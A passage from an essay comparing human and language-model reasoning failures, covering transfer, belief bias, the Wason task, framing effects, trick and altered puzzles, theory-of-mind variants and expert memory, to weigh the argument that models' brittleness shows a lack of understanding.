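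A model that fails in a new format may, like the school children, have a method that takes more working than the test allows, in which case extra time or step-by-step reasoning should help. Or, like the market children, it may have a good method for one format and a bad one for another. Its failure is then weak evidence of its ability in the first format but good evidence that it will struggle with other questions in the second. This may have been true of the reasoning model o3, which solved ARC's grid puzzles much better as numbers than as pictures, although poor vision could also explain the gap. To tell these cases apart, testers should give the model the same problem in both formats, because unmatched questions can make the effect of the format look far larger than it is.

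### Does anything transfer far?

In a 1993 passage that Bransford and Schwartz quote, the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed the research and concluded that transfer is rare and that its likelihood depends directly on how similar two situations are. This is essentially Thorndike's view, and the case of the market children is consistent with it.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have mostly supported this view of far transfer. Gilbert and Kim (2026) review several in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. One covered training in executive function, which includes skills such as ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. It found large improvements on similar tasks but no significant improvement on distant ones. Two others found that music lessons had no significant effect on other mental abilities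 after accounting for study quality. A 2019 analysis by Sala and colleagues described far-transfer effects as "small or null" and called the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". There is also contrary evidence, including meta-analyses that found wider benefits from learning to program and from education in general.

Most of this research asks whether practice at one thing, such as the violin, makes people better at another, such as algebra. It has less bearing on the argument from brittleness than it may seem to, because the premise of that argument is about someone who can solve a problem and then meets a changed version of it. Understanding the violin doesn't require being good at algebra, so a violinist who fails an algebra test is not a counterexample. The studies of market children are much more relevant than those of music lessons. The meta-analyses do bear on a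 broader claim that critics sometimes make, that people have general intelligence because they carry skills freely from one field to another, while machines do not. If far transfer is as rare as Sala and colleagues think, that claim is wrong about people.

Gilbert and Kim's study of a reading programme is one of the best recent cases for far transfer. The programme taught young American children about science and social studies through lessons, books and an app. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools, with 2,870 participating pupils, to receive the full three-year programme or only its final year. Children who received the full programme later did better at reading, as expected, and also at mathematics. The improvement in mathematics lasted into the fourth grade, 14 months after the programme ended.

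About half of this effect on mathematics came through better reading in the third grade, according to Gilbert and Kim's analysis. The mathematics test consisted largely of word problems, which helps explain why. One published question describes a cafeteria manager who orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and asks how many the manager ordered on Thursday. A child who can subtract may still see the word "more" and add, getting 2,130 instead of 372, but better readers are less likely to make this mistake.

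The random assignment of schools shows that the programme improved mathematics. Reading seems to account for half of the effect, and the other half remains unexplained. Reading's share is less certain than the overall effect because children's reading ability was not randomly assigned, but Gilbert and Kim found that unmeasured differences between children would have to be large to account for it. Thorndike could have accepted this result, because both school subjects require reading. Whether it counts as far transfer depends on whether distance is judged by the names of the subjects or by the skills that the tests require.

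Other work also suggests that far transfer depends on the demands two tasks share. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) argues that training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, should help exact calculation more than estimation, because exact calculation relies much more on keeping intermediate results in mind.

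Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for one average effect of far transfer, because studies that differ in subject, purpose and delay measure different things. In their view, there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and none under others. The same objection applies to asking whether language models "generalise". A model might perform well on a new subject but badly on a new format, and a single score for both would hide the difference.

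### Learning the new task

Bransford and Schwartz object that most experiments on transfer make people work alone on a new problem, with no chance to look anything up, try an idea or learn from a mistake. They call this "sequestered problem solving", by analogy with a jury isolated from outside information. They accept that such tests measure something real, but they think researchers should also measure how well earlier learning has prepared people to learn something new.

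Bransford, Schwartz and two colleagues asked fifth-graders and college students to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were badly inadequate. For example, none of the college students mentioned that baby eagles can become attached to the humans who feed them. On a standard test of transfer, the college students' extra years of education would appear to have made no difference. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders tended to ask about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked more about ecosystems, predators and whether the threats to eagles had changed.

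These are better questions for someone designing a plan. But people can ask good questions without learning from the answers, and the study, as Bransford and Schwartz describe it, did not measure whether the college students learned faster. The college students were also many years older, so their better questions may not have come from their education alone. A stronger test would measure learning directly. Suppose an experienced car driver and a beginner both fail a lorry-driving test on their first day, but the driver passes after five lessons and the beginner needs thirty. The first day's result would suggest that driving a car had taught the driver nothing useful, even though it had saved 25 lessons.

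This reply defends much of human transfer against the sceptics, but it also changes how to test machines. If people may show their understanding by learning a changed task quickly, then a model's understanding should not be judged only by its first answer to a changed problem. Testers could give it feedback or a few examples and count how many it needs, compared with people who receive the same help. Hardt's experiment with nested sentences did part of this by varying the number of solved examples. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer, because players have to discover the rules themselves and score more for using fewer actions.

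A person's first failure in a new setting can do harm even if they would improve quickly with practice. For example, a customer loses money when a seller gives them too little change.

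## Same problem, different content

Moving a sum from a market stall to a school test changes several things at once. To isolate the effect of subject matter, psychologists change only what a problem is about and keep its logical structure fixed. If people's answers also change, this is called a content effect. Anyone who grasps the structure should in principle be able to ignore the content, so content effects in people are a direct test of the argument from brittleness.

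### Four cards and a bar

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous test of this kind in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards does a person need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 can't show that the rule is broken, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. *Psychology Classics* (2012) reports that typically about 45% of people choose A and 4, 35% choose A alone, and only 4% choose A and 7.

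In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for under-age drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of people solved this version. The two problems correspond card by card:

| What the card shows | Letters and numbers | Drinkers | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | A | Beer | Yes |
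| The "if" part is false | K | Soft drink | No |
| The "then" part is true | 4 | Aged 25 | No |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | Aged 16 | Yes |

The versions also ask different questions. Wason asked whether a rule was true, while Griggs and Cox asked people to catch someone breaking one, which draws attention to the 16-year-old. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* describes a classroom version that asks whether the drinking rule is true of four people at a party, and every student answered correctly.

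Realistic content doesn't always help. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that British participants had done well with a rule about postage on sealed letters, but Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the result with Americans. According to a University of Sussex class handout, researchers have generally found that solving a concrete version first doesn't improve performance on the abstract one, and most participants don't recognise that the two problems have the same form.

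Failing an abstract reasoning problem is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand "if". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract problems right. Mathematicians use conditional statements every working day. If more than half of the people who understand "if" fail, then failure is at most twice as likely among people who don't, since their failure rate can't exceed 100%.

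### Conclusions people already believe

Content can also make bad reasoning look good. The argument "no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive" is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but most people think the conclusion is false. The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true but does not follow from the same premises.

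Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments like these and asked whether each conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
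| Invalid but believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Psychologists call this belief bias. The students still used logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, accepting far more valid than invalid arguments, but validity made much less difference when they agreed with the conclusion.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, compare two explanations of belief bias. People may check an argument only if they dislike its conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. If the second explanation is right, many of the errors would be errors of interpretation. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues tried to prevent that misunderstanding by telling students to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Yet 67% accepted the believable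 invalid conclusions, almost the same as the 66% in the second experiment, which had weaker instructions.

Another possibility is that people treat premises as probable, not certain. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that logic and belief need not be opposed in probabilistic theories of reasoning. On such a theory, someone who is sure that all cigarettes are addictive has good reason to doubt premises that imply otherwise. Such doubt is sensible in ordinary life, but the students were told to assume that the premises were true.

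In the third experiment, each student also judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second. Of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. A student's answer to the first argument therefore barely predicted their answer to the second, so the class was not split between students who could reason against their beliefs and students who couldn't.

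### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

Apple's researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. People find a disguised version of this puzzle hard even with the equivalent of three discs. Three monsters of different sizes hold globes, and the solver has to change the globes' sizes until each monster has one of the right size. Only one globe may change at a time. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change. No monster may change its globe to the size that a larger monster is holding.

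Each monster corresponds to a disc and each globe size to a peg, with the largest monster as the smallest disc. The second rule then means that only the top disc on a peg can be moved, and the third means that a disc can never be placed on a smaller one.

John Hayes and Herbert Simon found that people solved the ordinary three-disc puzzle in under 2 minutes on average but took about 29 minutes with the monsters, according to *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993). In a larger 1985 study by Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, one group averaged 14 minutes on the monster problem. The hardest version in that study took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with discs and pegs.

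Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, attribute the difference to memory. Players can see whether a disc move is legal, but in the monster version they have to imagine the globe at its new size, compare it with the others and remember an awkward rule, all at once. People spent most of their time making slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly, at about the same speed in every version.

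The monster problem is a poor example of brittleness because it preserves the original problem's structure but adds real work. Lewis and Spoor agree about the extra work but attribute the difficulty to imagining objects that change size, not to remembering them. Their participants averaged 42 minutes with pencil and paper and 23 minutes when they could change the globes by clicking on a screen, though one group had only six people and the other ten.

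People can also get better at a disguised problem without recognizing what it shares with the one they practiced. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?* (Gunzelmann and Blessing, 2000), 37 people solved 12 problems in each of three versions of the puzzle. Practice on one version made people faster at a disguised one, but only two could accurately describe what the versions had in common.

### Five early language models

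Lampinen and colleagues compared people and language models on newly written problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They tested 985 people in Britain and five models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models both did well, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and models both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. On Wason's task, a realistic rule about showing passports was easier than an arbitrary one about plural words. This difference was clear for people and three of the models, and less clear for the other two.

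However, the models were generally more accurate than people on Wason's task, and they made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentioned, like A and 4. The models did this less often and were more likely to pick a card like K, for which the "if" part is false.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the models' content effects. The models may have copied human errors from their training text, or they may have learned for themselves that believable statements are usually the right ones to predict, as people learn that believable conclusions are usually safe to accept.

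### Coffee, stew and 46 models

Few people practise syllogisms, so content effects might be confined to artificial problems. To test this, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 short questions about everyday cause and effect, each with two possible answers. In one, a box is east of Ali, who then turns around, and the question is whether the box is now east or west of Ali. The correct answer is east. In another, an empty glass stands on a table while Ali fills the sink, and the question is whether the glass is wet or dry.

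The 142 participants, recruited online, got 71% right. Guessing alone would have scored 50%, so someone who knew 42% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get 71%. Of the 46 language models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, and neither is among the newest models now.

Many of the weaker models had trouble with the same kinds of questions as people. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed the state of an object, 79% when it did not, and 58% when the question was about the compass direction of something nearby. Google's small model Gemma 4 12B got 61% overall, but its accuracy across question types correlated closely with people's (0.89).

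In a further set of questions, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the objects. In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. They chose "colder", the intended answer, 79% of the time. When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

To find out whether people were just guessing, the researchers tested another 70 participants and later repeated the questions each had got wrong. People tended to make the same errors again and defended their answers when asked to explain them.

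The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads had a larger effect on the answer when the researchers changed the content, such as from a painting to a mountain, and others when they changed the structure, such as from north to south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma made its answers much less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. Fifteen models showed the same pattern on average.

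Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. By this they mean responding to a whole situation, including its details, based on how much it resembles familiar ones, instead of applying an abstract model of how things work. They argue that if sensitivity to content proved a system wasn't really reasoning, people wouldn't really reason either.

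### Did people get the stew wrong?

The stew result is too extreme to be ordinary error. People who were guessing would have got about half right, so a score below 1% means almost everyone chose the other answer. They probably assumed Ali was heating the stew, because people heat stew on stoves and a storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason. Coffee more often comes from a machine or a kettle, which would explain why fewer people connected it with the stove. Someone who fills in the story this way understands heat but has answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers meant.

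This is still a content effect, since the stew changed the answer. But the effect is on how people read the story, so it gives little reason to doubt that they have an abstract model of heating and cooling.

The compass results are harder to dismiss, because turning around doesn't change whether a box is east or west. But content had a modest effect on these questions. People answered 58% correctly for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones such as cities, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from the compass directions themselves. At least one question was also faulty, if participants saw it as the paper prints it. In it, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who then goes west. That puts Mark northwest of Milwaukee, but the options are northeast and southeast.

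The retest is good evidence against pure guessing, but not against the possibility that people interpreted the question differently, because someone who pictures the stew on the stove will probably picture it there again. Its main statistic is also hard to interpret. Studdiford and Lupyan report that a first error raised the likelihood of a second by a factor of 3.84, but they describe repeating only the questions people had got wrong, which leaves no first-time successes for comparison. The share of errors that people repeated would be clearer, since a guesser would repeat about half.

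### Similar errors, different causes

Matching errors can have different causes, as when one student misunderstands a question and another copies the answer. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned the results of human reasoning without the reasoning itself. In the stew example, a person might answer "warmer" after working out what Ali was trying to do, while a model might give the same answer because "stew", "stove" and "warmer" often occur together. Studdiford and Lupyan checked two simple measures of how predictable the wording was, and these did not account for the resemblance, but a model can learn much subtler regularities than those.

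Switching off attention heads can show what causes the resemblance in the models, but not what causes the errors in people. Even for the models, the result has a less interesting explanation. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing other heads did, and the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, which later layers depend on. Damaging a part that every answer needs would make a model less like people whatever that part did. A fairer test would compare removing these heads with removing random heads from the same layers.

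The most accurate models resembled people less, because they avoided many common human errors. Training on human text therefore doesn't force a model to reproduce those errors. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the inside of the most accurate models, so their experiments only provide evidence about models whose errors are more like people's. They suspect that the best models also match patterns, using abstractions better suited to the task.

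### Good reasoning with too little time

Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge the rival explanation that people do reason from sound models of the world but have limited time, memory and attention. The monster puzzle supports it, because people did well once they had learned the rules and freed some memory. Lampinen and colleagues' results on Wason's task also support it. Participants as a whole did no better than chance, but the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning on the everyday questions that people more often got wrong, which suggests those questions take more work.

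None of this is conclusive. The slow participants may have been more careful or more able, and they still did no better than chance on the arbitrary rules. Offering a bonus for a correct answer made no significant difference. Limits alone also can't explain the answers to the stew question, because the coffee question is just as long and takes the same steps. A hurried reasoner would need a shortcut that treats the two questions differently, such as "food near a lit stove gets warm". But that shortcut is itself a kind of pattern matching, so the two explanations are more similar than they seem. They differ on whether people also have an abstract model that they would use if they had more time.

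One way to find out would be to have people draw the scene before they answer. Those who drew the stew on the stove would have read the story differently. Those who drew it on the table and answered "colder" would have had a sound model but needed a reason to use it. Answering "warmer" after drawing it on the table would be strong evidence for pattern matching.

Whichever explanation is right, the human results change how much a machine's failure on these questions counts as evidence. Nearly all adults know that hot food cools on a table. If more than 99% of them miss the stew question, a machine that lacks this knowledge is at most 1.01 times as likely to miss it as one that has it, so a miss is almost no evidence that the knowledge is lacking. About 21% miss the coffee question, so the ratio there could be up to 4.8. Someone who tests a machine by changing the content of a problem therefore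 needs separate human scores for each version, because an average would overstate how often people miss the coffee question and understate how often they miss the stew question.

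## Framing effects and trick questions

The stew question probably misled people by accident, but psychologists have often written questions that are meant to mislead. Some describe the same facts in different words, and if people's judgments change with the wording, the change is called a framing effect. Others contain a false detail, invite a quick wrong answer or have no answer at all.

### Questions that mislead people

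In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted, and to choose between two health programmes. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die under each.

| Programme | Wording about lives saved (152 students) | Wording about deaths (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 400 people die: 22% chose it |
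| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so both descriptions in each row are of the same programme. Yet support for the certain outcome was 50 percentage points lower when the wording mentioned deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but someone who sees that the descriptions are equivalent has no reason to switch. Professionals such as doctors also show framing effects.

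In the same year, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published a study of questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The participants knew that the Ark was Noah's, but about 80% answered "two". The error depends on how well the wrong word fits. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. Many people don't notice when a question calls him a cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. One explanation is that readers compare each word only roughly with what they remember, so they miss a wrong word that is a close match.

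Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Kahneman and Frederick reported that 50% of the Princeton students and 56% of the University of Michigan students they tested got this wrong. Frederick found that people do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. This problem has the same structure and more awkward numbers, but no tempting answer comes to mind.

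Practice can mislead people too. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out 100 units of water using jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units. They could do this by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with the same solution, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method still works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. About four in five people used the long method on problems like this. He then gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25, where only the short method works. Textbooks usually report that 64% of those who had practised the long method failed to solve this problem, compared with 5% of those who had not.

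Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 French children, aged about seven to nine, that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an answer from those numbers.

Nearly all the adults in these studies had the knowledge they needed, such as how to subtract 3 from 28 or who built the Ark. They are therefore counterexamples to the premise that anyone who understands a domain can handle irrelevant changes. The children are less clear counterexamples, because some may not have realised that a school problem can lack an answer.

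### Altered puzzles

Early language models made errors on similar questions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked which artist had designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 missed the false detail in 72% of such questions. A 2023 version of the study found that ChatGPT mostly avoided these errors.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then altered classic puzzles, which models had probably memorized, so that the familiar answer was wrong, much as Luchins did with the last set of jars. They write beside one example that "a human can solve it instantly", and they conclude that models do significantly worse than humans, but they report no human scores. Three people judged whether the models' answers matched the official ones, which is a different task from solving the puzzles. The claim about human solvers is a doubtful assumption,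 given how often people missed the trick-free riddles of Fascendini and colleagues.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms, and the first is "full of fireplace of raging fires". The official answer is that this room is safe because the fire is in a fireplace, but many people would take the room to be on fire.

Other researchers did test people on altered problems, and their results favour the critics. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took a type of problem found in Frederick's test and replaced people working together, whose output depends on their number, with people walking together, who cover the same distance however many of them there are. People found the altered problems easier than the originals, while the models did significantly worse. In 52.8% of their wrong answers, the models used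 the original method and let the number of walkers affect the distance.

*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) found that GPT-4 was sensitive to the wording of problems about counting combinations, while rewording made no significant difference to students' performance. Only five students attempted each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Stronger models seem less vulnerable to trick questions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one detail in each of a set of scientific problems, so that the standard method gave a particular wrong answer. It counted a model as tricked only if all the model's numbers were within 2% of that wrong answer, which separated these failures from ordinary mistakes. The best models lost little accuracy, partly because the study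 kept a problem only if a leading model could solve it.

### Altered stories about beliefs

Theory-of-mind tests are a more direct check on what critics assume about people. In a standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made the bag transparent. When completing a sentence about Sam's belief, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

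Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave stories with Ullman's alterations to 757 people. GPT models did badly on them, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. The participants may have followed the familiar script or not considered what follows from a container being transparent, but the experiment could not separate these explanations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite this result and recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming that it is close to perfect.

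Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step the models were missing. GPT-4 got stories with a transparent container right only about 20% of the time. Calling the container "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. The last addition nearly gives away the answer, but GPT-3.5 still got only 54% right with it. GPT-4 could apparently work out what the character wanted once it was told that she recognised the contents, but it had failed to infer this from the transparent container.

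De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories using Ullman's types of change, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-5 and three other reasoning models handled most of the changes, but nearly all of them failed on two types. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer seems to be that Adu would come in and see the flower on the suitcase. The researchers consider the change trivial for anyone who pictures the scene, but they report scores only for models, and a person might well say that Adu would look on the chest first.

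### Extra sentences and different wording

An irrelevant detail can also lead a solver to the wrong answer. One problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) describes a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and adds that five of them are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 17 percentage points lower on problems with details like this. The study didn't test people, so it can't show how often they would make the same mistake.

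*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how superficial changes to questions from standard tests affect newer models. The changes were typos, stray punctuation, irrelevant material such as emotional phrases, and paraphrasing. The table gives the loss from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six tests.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
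|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words and spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Added material | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly, reducing its average loss on three of the changes to words from 2.8 points to 2.4. Both companies have since released stronger models. Human experts checked whether a sample of the altered questions still contained the information needed to answer them, but the main text gives no human scores. Most people would probably cope with a few typos, but it is harder to guess how well they would do with missing words.

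In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied how leading questions affect models' answers. They gave nine models descriptions of legal, financial and medical cases and asked about each case in dozens of ways. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55% to 62% with neutral wording and 70% to 90% when the question named the right answer. Naming a wrong answer usually lowered their scores. No model answered every yes-or-no question correctly for any case.

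That last result sounds worse than it is. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no questions, so someone with a 5% chance of error on each would get a whole case right only about 4% of the time (0.95⁶³). Some of the wording is also confusing. If a case does concern the courts, the official answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is "No", but a person might say "Yes" and mean that it is one. Kim and colleagues' main text gives no human scores, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency is unique to machines. The nine models were open, had at most 70 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning. They averaged only 52% to 61% on the yes-or-no questions, and guessing would score about 50%.

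### Listening for what the speaker meant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, which includes saying only what is relevant. If a friend asks when a shop closes on "Sunday the 14th" and Sunday is the 15th, most people answer for Sunday, sometimes without noticing the mistake.

People usually assume that a question has an answer and that the details in it matter, which makes some wrong answers reasonable. School problems nearly always have an answer, so a child has good reason to look for one. The Swiss psychologist Kurt Reusser described a pupil who had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil knew enough about ages to reject 125 + 5 and 125 − 5 as too high, then settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. Similarly, people who mention that some kiwis are small usually have a reason, perhaps that they threw the small ones away. And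 a storyteller who says that Sam reads the label implies that the label matters, even though Sam can see the popcorn.

But this defence doesn't always succeed when researchers test it. David Mandel argued that people given the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two wordings describe different programmes. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the options said "exactly". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson then tested the precise wording themselves and still found the effect. Ambiguity may contribute to the effect, but it is probably not the main cause.

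Politeness doesn't explain the Moses illusion either, because Erickson and Mattson had told participants to say "wrong" if they noticed an error. Participants may have corrected the question automatically, which is a useful habit when small mistakes are common, but they didn't decide to overlook the error. The bat-and-ball question has no mistake to correct, so anyone who answers "10 cents" has lost track of a clear sentence. Likewise, no charitable reading makes the long method work on the last set of water jars.

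### Repair or failure to read

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the Moses illusion with a model's failure on an altered riddle about a car crash, and argues that such errors don't show that a capacity is missing. The model's error might even be defended as an attempt to answer the question the user meant to ask, since people who type a famous puzzle into a chatbot may misremember it, and many presumably want the usual answer.

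One puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues has three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along an edge. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is 0. Picking a direction that is already fixed isn't random, so the phrase looks like a slip. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. The researchers counted this as a failure, but the reply is sensible because the reader can see what the model assumed and correct it.

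The defence is much weaker when the change is unlikely to be a slip. Nobody accidentally adds a sentence saying that a bag is transparent, or stops the locker puzzle after the second person. A model's explanation can also weaken the defence. In the usual puzzle about the condemned man, the lions in the third room have not eaten for three years, so they are dead. The altered version changes this to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or very weak after three days. A solver who suspected a slip would have said that "three days" was probably meant to be "three years", but these models repeated the new number and gave a false reason for keeping the old answer.

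If a model doesn't mention the change, testers can warn it that the question may be altered or unanswerable. A solver who took the change for a slip and corrected it then has a reason to stop, while one who missed the change may make the same mistake again. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. In one problem, which resembles the one about the captain, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to say how many she sold in April and June. Each of 43 science and engineering students received one altered problem and a different unaltered one. Students who missed the trap got a warning and another try. The models received the warning at the start of a separate run.

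| Solver | Unaltered problems, no warning | Altered problems, no warning | Altered problems, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.6% | 83.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4 | 70.3% | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5% | 19.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.7% | 7.7% | 26.5% |

The warning eliminated about 70% of the students' errors but only 20% to 27% of these models' errors, so most of the models' errors were probably not deliberate repairs. The models' scores on unaltered problems changed by less than three points, so the warning did not simply make them call everything unsolvable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a request to try again is a strong hint. The models are also from 2024. Without a warning, the reasoning model o1-preview spotted 67.7% of the traps on OpenAI's website but only 38.1% through its API.

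Warnings also had a modest effect in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study, where telling five open models not to use memorised solutions or assume standard interpretations raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Many of Luchins's participants likewise kept using the long method after he told them not to be blind, though more than half dropped it.

An error that persists after a warning suggests that the solver still hasn't taken in the change to the question, but it doesn't show that the solver lacks the knowledge to deal with it. Someone who has just answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark will usually agree at once that the Ark was Noah's. Zhao and colleagues checked for such knowledge by asking models simple questions about the idea behind each trap. For example, a solver needs to know that √13 is not an integer to see that x² + x = 3 has no integer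 solution. Claude 3 Opus answered 87.7% of these simple questions correctly, so it usually had the knowledge it failed to use.

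## Experts facing unfamiliar problems

Zhao and colleagues had to ask extra questions to find out whether a model knew the idea behind each trap. Chess masters, physicians and philosophy professors hardly need this check, because nobody doubts that they understand their fields. If a change that shouldn't matter makes them fail too, a defender of the argument from brittleness can't easily reply that they never understood the subject.

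### Habit in chess and bridge

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds each to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the other two.

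Strong chess players generally remember random positions better than weak players do, though their advantage is much smaller than with real positions. Gobet and Simon (1996) found this by reviewing experiments in which players saw random positions for 3 to 10 seconds. Psychologists had long taken Chase and Simon's result to mean that an expert's advantage disappears when the material is meaningless, but that study tested only one player at each level and could easily have missed a small advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled studies of expert memory and also found that experts keep some advantage with random material.

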